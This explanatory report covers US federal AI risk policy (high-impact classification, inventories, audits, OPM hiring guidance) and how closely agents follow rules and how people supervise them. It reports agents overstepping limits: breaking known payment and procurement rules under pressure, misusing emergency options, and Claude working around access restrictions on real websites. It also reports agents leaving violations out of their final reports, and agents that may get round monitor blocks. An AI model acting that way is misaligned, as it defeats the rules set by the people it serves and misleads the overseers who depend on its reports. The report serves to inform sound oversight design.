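Pilots are exempt from the seven practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

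Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, along with a summary of each waiver and each decision to lift the presumption, with the reasons. The Department of Defense does not have to list individual uses. It had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that did not comply. The 2024 policy let agencies ask for more time (Biometric Update, *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*), but the 2025 memo has no procedure for extensions.

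The memo requires officials to stop using a non-compliant tool, but nothing in it makes the tool stop working when its impact assessment is missing. An agency could enforce the requirement by having its IT department cut off the tool's access to data on the deadline, unless the chief AI officer had recorded that the tool complied.

### What agencies reported

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, agencies listed 351 uses, or 16.5% of the total, under a wider test that included AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The share fell partly because NASA began to include research projects, which increased its list from 18 uses to 425. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, still lower than the year before.

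Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact but that they decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They accepted about four times as many uses as high-impact.

Brookings found that inventory entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have had safeguards that they didn't record, and these inventories covered the year before the deadline. But readers could not tell from a blank field whether a system had gone untested or the agency had just not documented the tests.

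In April, FedScoop followed up with 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do and filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, after retiring four others or moving them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

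Waivers were very rare. FedScoop describes one that excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, which the memo did not require because the Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies probably had little use for waivers because it is easier to class a use as not high-impact, which exempts it from all seven required practices at once. A waiver usually covers only one practice, needs the chief AI officer's approval and is reviewed every year.

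### What auditors found

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general picked eight AI uses from the department's inventory whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact, and asked for the analysis behind each classification (USDA Office of Inspector General, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The department had not performed or documented the reviews as required. It had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. Of its 82 operational AI uses, 73 had started without the security authorisation that the department requires for every IT system.

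The eight cases show that the department had not checked the AI uses an outsider would check first. They were hand-picked, so they can't show how often the department misclassifies its AI. The department accepted the findings and promised to make an impact assessment template compulsory for all AI uses, with a target date of 30 September 2026.

The inspectors also could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own uses once a year. GAO found that the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, left out several AI tools that officials said were contracted to help build criminal cases. It also found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. Omissions are worse than wrong labels because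 outsiders cannot question how a tool is classified if they don't know about it.

### A licence plate reader at ICE

The record of one tool shows how much can be left out between classification and monitoring. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, put a system called License Plate Capture and Analysis into operation in September 2025. The department classed it as high-impact, which was the natural choice because the memo presumes that police tracking of private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact.

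ICE then had until April to test the tool, assess its impact and set up monitoring. For a plate reader, monitoring might mean checking how often it confuses an 8 with a B and whether officers stop the wrong driver as a result. In the department's January inventory, every field about safeguards was marked "in-progress", and the April deadline passed without an update.

The revised inventory came out in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the old one. ICE now listed the tool as a pilot, about ten months after it had gone into operation, and gave no reason for the change. The safeguard fields were empty. If the tool really is a small, temporary trial that the chief AI officer has certified, ICE may lawfully run it without the seven practices, though drivers on a public road can hardly opt out of it. ICE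 may also be monitoring the tool without publishing anything, but the public record contains no sign of monitoring.

A better example in the same inventory is Answer Engine, the Transportation Security Administration's screening tool. The agency raised its classification to high-impact and described its safeguards, but the tool went live on 11 June with the appeal process marked as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or refused travel.

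### How a decision becomes human on paper

Agencies classify their own systems, and they can easily justify a lower-risk label by saying that the AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Of the AI uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 32 lost their high-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies gave the "principal basis" reason for more than half of the 32.

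OPM's August 2026 guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), applies the same reasoning to recruitment. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, OPM generally does not treat the output as a principal basis for the decision. AI can therefore screen résumés, score and rank candidates, and recommend that the agency reject an applicant without being classed as high-impact. Earlier that year, ICE retired its own résumé screener, which it had labelled high-impact.

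Under Kupor's conditions, the official must review the whole application as well as the AI's summary, justify the result from the original documents, and be someone who would have reached the same result without the AI. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. This is stricter than New York City's similar test, which a recruiter can often avoid by claiming to have the final say.

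The conditions are hard to reconcile with the guidance's aim of faster hiring. Suppose a vacancy attracts 600 applications and an official needs ten minutes to read each one, or 100 hours in all. The AI saves very little of that time if the official still reads everything. If it cuts the work to ten hours, the official spends one minute on each application, and it is hard to believe that the review is independent. The more time the tool saves at this stage, the weaker the agency's case that the tool isn't a principal basis for its decisions.

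A personnel file also cannot prove that an official would have reached the same result alone. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people followed biased recommendations even when they considered the recommendations unimportant. An agency could test for this influence by having officials decide some cases without the AI, but the memo no longer requires testing or monitoring once the agency has classed the tool as not high-impact. OPM still asks for some accuracy checks on samples when AI screens résumés. Those checks would reveal wrong summaries, but not whether an official relied on summaries that looked correct.

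Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Officials could answer that much more reliably. The safeguards would then also cover many minor tools, such as the asylum officer's search engine, so agencies would need lighter requirements for those.

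### The case for letting agencies decide

The officials who run a process know best what they do with the AI's output. One office may use a résumé tool to find certificates, and another may use the same product to eliminate applicants. A central reviewer who saw only the product's name would have to give both uses the same label. Central review would also be slow. At two days per use, 3,600 uses would take 7,200 working days, or a year's work for about 33 people, and many of the uses would have changed by the time the reviewers finished.

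Agencies can also be too cautious. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues that excessive caution about the high-impact standard was discouraging the use of AI, while hiring took 87 days on average. The Department of Energy originally classed Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant, as high-impact at one laboratory. Assessing such a product against every decision it might affect would take staff away from systems that identify suspects or help diagnose patients.

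The matched inventories give some support to this view. About 85% of the uses that agencies flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label under the narrower test, and eight other uses gained one. Most officials evidently did not use the new wording to escape their duties, though the figures don't cover uses that nobody flagged in either year.

These are good reasons to let agencies make the first classification, but not to leave it unchecked. The memo requires an independent reviewer only for uses that an agency has accepted as high-impact. The reviewer would be more useful earlier, examining every decision to lift the presumption and a random sample of the other uses outside the high-impact category. At two days each, one person could review all 110 lifted presumptions in about a year.

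## Whether agents keep to rules and reviewers keep checking

The federal policy, like the invented shop's table of permissions, relies partly on agents keeping to written limits and on people noticing when they don't. Controls enforced by software reduce this reliance, but they can't cover every rule. Researchers have tested how well agents follow written rules, and companies that sell agents have begun to publish data on how closely people supervise them.

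### Serving customers under a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent gets a company's written policy and a set of tools, then talks to a customer played by another language model. Afterwards, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. An agent that pays a refund the policy forbids fails the task, even if it gave a convincing explanation.

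An agent can fail without breaking a rule, for example by forgetting to change an address. It can also make a false promise without lowering its score. It might wrongly tell a customer to claim a bereavement fare after the flight, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and still leave the database as it should be.

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks in a test developed by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt. The old and new scores are not strictly comparable because Sierra has corrected some tasks whose expected answers were wrong, as its *τ³-Bench* explains.

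In March 2026 Sierra added harder tasks, set in the customer support department of an invented financial company. The agent has to search 698 documents for the rules, and an average task needs information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The agent must find both policies, work out which request to handle first, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy.

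Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has newer scores than Sierra's, from its own separate runs:

| Tested by | Model | Tasks completed at the first attempt | Tasks completed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 50.5% | – |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 50.7% | – |
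| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The best score has doubled in nine months, but the leading model still fails almost half of the tasks. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty, since GPT-5.2 completed only about 40% of the tasks even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. Many models also take the right action and then add one that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. A bank could prevent unwanted disputes by having its software open one only after the customer confirms it.

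Agents do much worse on the phone than in text. In Sierra's voice tests, agents completed 26–38% of tasks when callers interrupted them or were in noisy places, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. Voice agents often misheard a name or an email address and then could not verify the customer. A shop should therefore test a phone agent separately before giving it the same permissions as its email agent.

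### Why consistency matters more than the average

Yao and colleagues also measured how many tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts, because an average score doesn't show whether the agent fails at the same requests every time or at different ones. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight. GPT-4o completed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

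Consistency affects which permissions a company can safely give an agent. Suppose the shop receives ten kinds of request equally often. One agent always mishandles late returns and always gets the other nine kinds right. Another has a 90% chance of getting any request right. Both average 90%, but the shop can make the first agent safe by sending late returns to a clerk. This wouldn't work for the second agent, because it can get any kind of request wrong.

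GPT-5.5 was more predictable than its average success rate of 37.4% suggests. If it had that chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them on all four attempts. It actually completed 20.6%, so many of its successes came from tasks it could do repeatedly. A bank could look for such tasks in its own tests and permit only those. It should run more than four attempts per task, though, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time still has a 41% chance of passing four in a row.

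### When finishing the job means breaking a rule

A policy is hardest to follow when the agent must break it to finish its task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 such situations in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. For example, a finance procedure may require two signatures before a payment, but the payment tool shows that one is missing. The user has gone and no approver is available. The agent can do the permitted part of the work and report the rest, or it can make the payment anyway.

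The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In some runs the user stated the rule, and in others it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran the tasks with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent's instructions told it not to stop until the work was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average shares of runs in which agents broke the rule:

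| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent used any work tool. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. They most often did so by using an emergency option in the software, although the conditions for using it did not apply. Their final reports often left the violation out, so a manager who reads only the report may never learn of it and would do better to check the tool's own log.

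Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%. Lee and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, and every situation they used forced a conflict, so a company should not expect violation rates this high in ordinary work. Given the difference between the two columns, a company that keeps its rules in a handbook should repeat the relevant ones in the agent's instructions. It should also set the payment tool to reject payments without the required signature, and put the emergency option behind a person's login.

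Some models also comply less often when told that a rule is weakly enforced. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent and choose a toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When told that the law required the certificate, with no mention of a penalty, ten models complied every time. When also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%.

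The fine equalled what the company would save by breaking the law, so any chance of escaping an audit made breaking it cheaper on average. Some models seem to have weighed the fine like any other business cost. A company should therefore give its agent the rule as a command, without mentioning the penalty. This won't be enough if a manager can persuade the agent to break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues found that managers' authorisations and tight budgets also caused many violations.

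In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b complied at least 96% of the time in four set-ups that the researchers used to compare models. The same model broke 90% of the document rules in Lee and colleagues' test. The tests differ in many ways, but gpt-oss-120b may be much more likely to follow a rule in the agent's prompt, which is where Okamoto and colleagues put it. A company choosing a model should test it with the rules placed where its own agent will find them.

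An agent may also keep to the rules only while its target is easy. In a simulation in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models made trades to meet a target. None broke a rule while a permitted trade could meet it. Once the target rose beyond that, they broke the rules in 87.5% of decisions on average. There were no violations in a comparison group whose target never rose. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rules at least 90% of the time in a single step, so a manager would get no gradual warning. A company should repeat its tests whenever it raises a target, because a good result at the old target may mean very little.

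Companies can also make the problem worse by measuring only how many jobs an agent finishes. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that high success rates under pressure often came with sharp falls in compliance. A manager who picks the agent that completes the most jobs might therefore pick one that ignores procedure.

Asking a model to review the finished work may help. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. They broke rules in 0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and most did so in at least a quarter. Some later judged their own actions unethical, so a model may recognise a violation in a log even if it would commit the same one itself. But in Anthropic's shop, the supervising agent shared Claudius's blind spots, which is a reason not to rely on model review alone.

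Sometimes an agent cannot follow a rule because it lacks the facts. Suppose the shop forbids marketing emails to customers who have opted out, but its customer list shows the agent only names and addresses. An agent trying to follow the rule will still email the wrong people. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models on cases of this kind. Software that checked each action against business records caught violations much more accurately than a filter that looked only at the content. The shop could therefore have its email tool check the opt-out list before sending, without showing the agent the list.

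### Restrictions in real use

Agents also get around limits outside simulations. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

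A list of cases can't show how often an agent behaves this way, and Anthropic can report only the cases it found. Still, the cases resemble what Lee and colleagues saw in simulation, where agents put finishing the task ahead of a limit they had read. Companies should expect this from capable agents and plan for it. They can state in the instructions that reporting what blocked the task counts as a satisfactory result, so that the agent has an acceptable way to stop. The software should also alert somebody when an agent keeps trying different ways to get something it has been refused, since the next attempt may work.

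### How people supervise agents

If agents sometimes break written rules, much depends on the people watching them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without approval.

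Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also stopped Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

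That is plausible, but an interruption does not always catch a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study does not measure how many errors users missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, so experience may explain less of the change than it seems to. Anthropic, which sells the agent, uses these results to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

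Only 0.8% of the actions in the larger sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company that required approval for every irreversible action would interrupt its staff about eight times per thousand actions. Because every small step counts as an action, the rate varies with the task, and each company needs to measure its own. An agent that opens 60 files and then sends one email has taken one irreversible action in 61, while an agent at the shop that looks up an order, checks the tracking and replies has taken one in three.

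Nearly half of the actions in that sample were software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and review it before release, so they can let an agent continue and correct it later. A loan officer can't test a refusal this way. Anthropic's data are good evidence that programmers hand over approvals as they gain experience with one product, but they do not show that the same habit would be safe in lending or medicine, where checking the agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

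Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on what managers know. In the survey that Pogorelec reported, 59% of managers said their agents could work without routine checks or without human sign-off. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions. It regards such estimates as upper limits because Claude, which it used to classify the actions, sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. Both figures can be right, since the first counts managers' answers about their teams and the second counts individual actions, many of them in programming. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that agents in live use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

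The managers may be wrong about their own firms. Only about half of the respondents in Zorz's survey could audit everything an agent does, so the other firms' answers about what agents do without approval are partly guesses.

### What a low override rate means

Companies that require approval can at least count how often reviewers refuse. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports, citing Anthropic's data, that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. The low refusal rate could mean that agents rarely ask for anything unreasonable, or that people approve requests without reading them.

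Suppose the shop's agent handles 400 requests a day and gets 2% wrong, which makes 8 errors. A clerk who catches 60% of them stops about five and lets about three through. If the clerk rejects nothing else, the override rate is 1.2%. Very different combinations of agent and clerk produce the same rate:

| Requests the agent gets wrong | Errors the clerk catches | Override rate | Errors that get through each day |
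|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 1.2% | About 3 |
| 12% | 10% | 1.2% | About 43 |

The override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerk catches, so the shop can't work out either from the override rate alone. It can measure the share the clerk catches by inserting errors it already knows about. Airports do something similar when they show X-ray screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bag.

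The shop might add five false proposals a day to the clerk's queue, such as a refund for the wrong customer, and have the software discard any that the clerk approves. Suppose that after 20 days the clerk has caught 60 of the 100 and has also correctly rejected 96 of the agent's own proposals. If the clerk catches real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 160, and 64 got through. With only 100 inserted errors, the clerk's true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so between 41 and 96 errors may have got through. Even so, the shop now knows that the agent is fairly accurate and that the clerk misses a large share of its errors.

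The inserted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A clerk who spots a £9,000 refund for a kettle may still miss a £35 refund that came two days too late. The shop can fairly tell clerks that it inserts errors, as long as they don't know which ones. This will probably make them more careful, but the shop then has to keep inserting errors or the measured rate will no longer apply. The hiring experiment in Washington and the trial with doctors in Pakistan also used planted bad advice, which affected people's decisions in both cases.

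Having a second person reread approved requests also helps, because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to insert. But it is a slow way to measure how well the clerk checks. In the example, fewer than 1% of the approved requests contain an error, so a random sample of 100 has about a 44% chance of containing none.

If the clerk misses too many errors, the shop can send fewer requests for review. Checking 400 requests at one minute each takes almost seven hours, and few people could concentrate on them all day. The clerk could instead spend four minutes on each of the 100 riskiest requests and perhaps catch 90% of the errors among them. If those 100 contain six of the day's eight errors, the clerk catches 5.4 on average instead of 4.8. If they contain only four, the clerk catches 3.6, which is worse than before. Reviewing fewer requests therefore helps only if the shop can predict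 well which ones contain errors.

Some companies now use a model to decide which of an agent's actions a person needs to see. Cursor, the maker of the code editor, uses one to check actions that fixed rules don't cover. It blocks about 4% of those it checks and explains why to the agent, which can then try something safer. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Anthropic has a similar system and gives an example of what it should block. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete versions stored on a remote server. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the versions on their own computer.

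A block rate of 4% is as ambiguous as an override rate. A company can test the checking model with inserted errors, as it would test a clerk, but at much less cost. It should also log what the agent does after each block, to see whether the agent addresses the objection, for example by limiting the deletion to the user's own computer, or works around it by finding another command to delete the same remote files.
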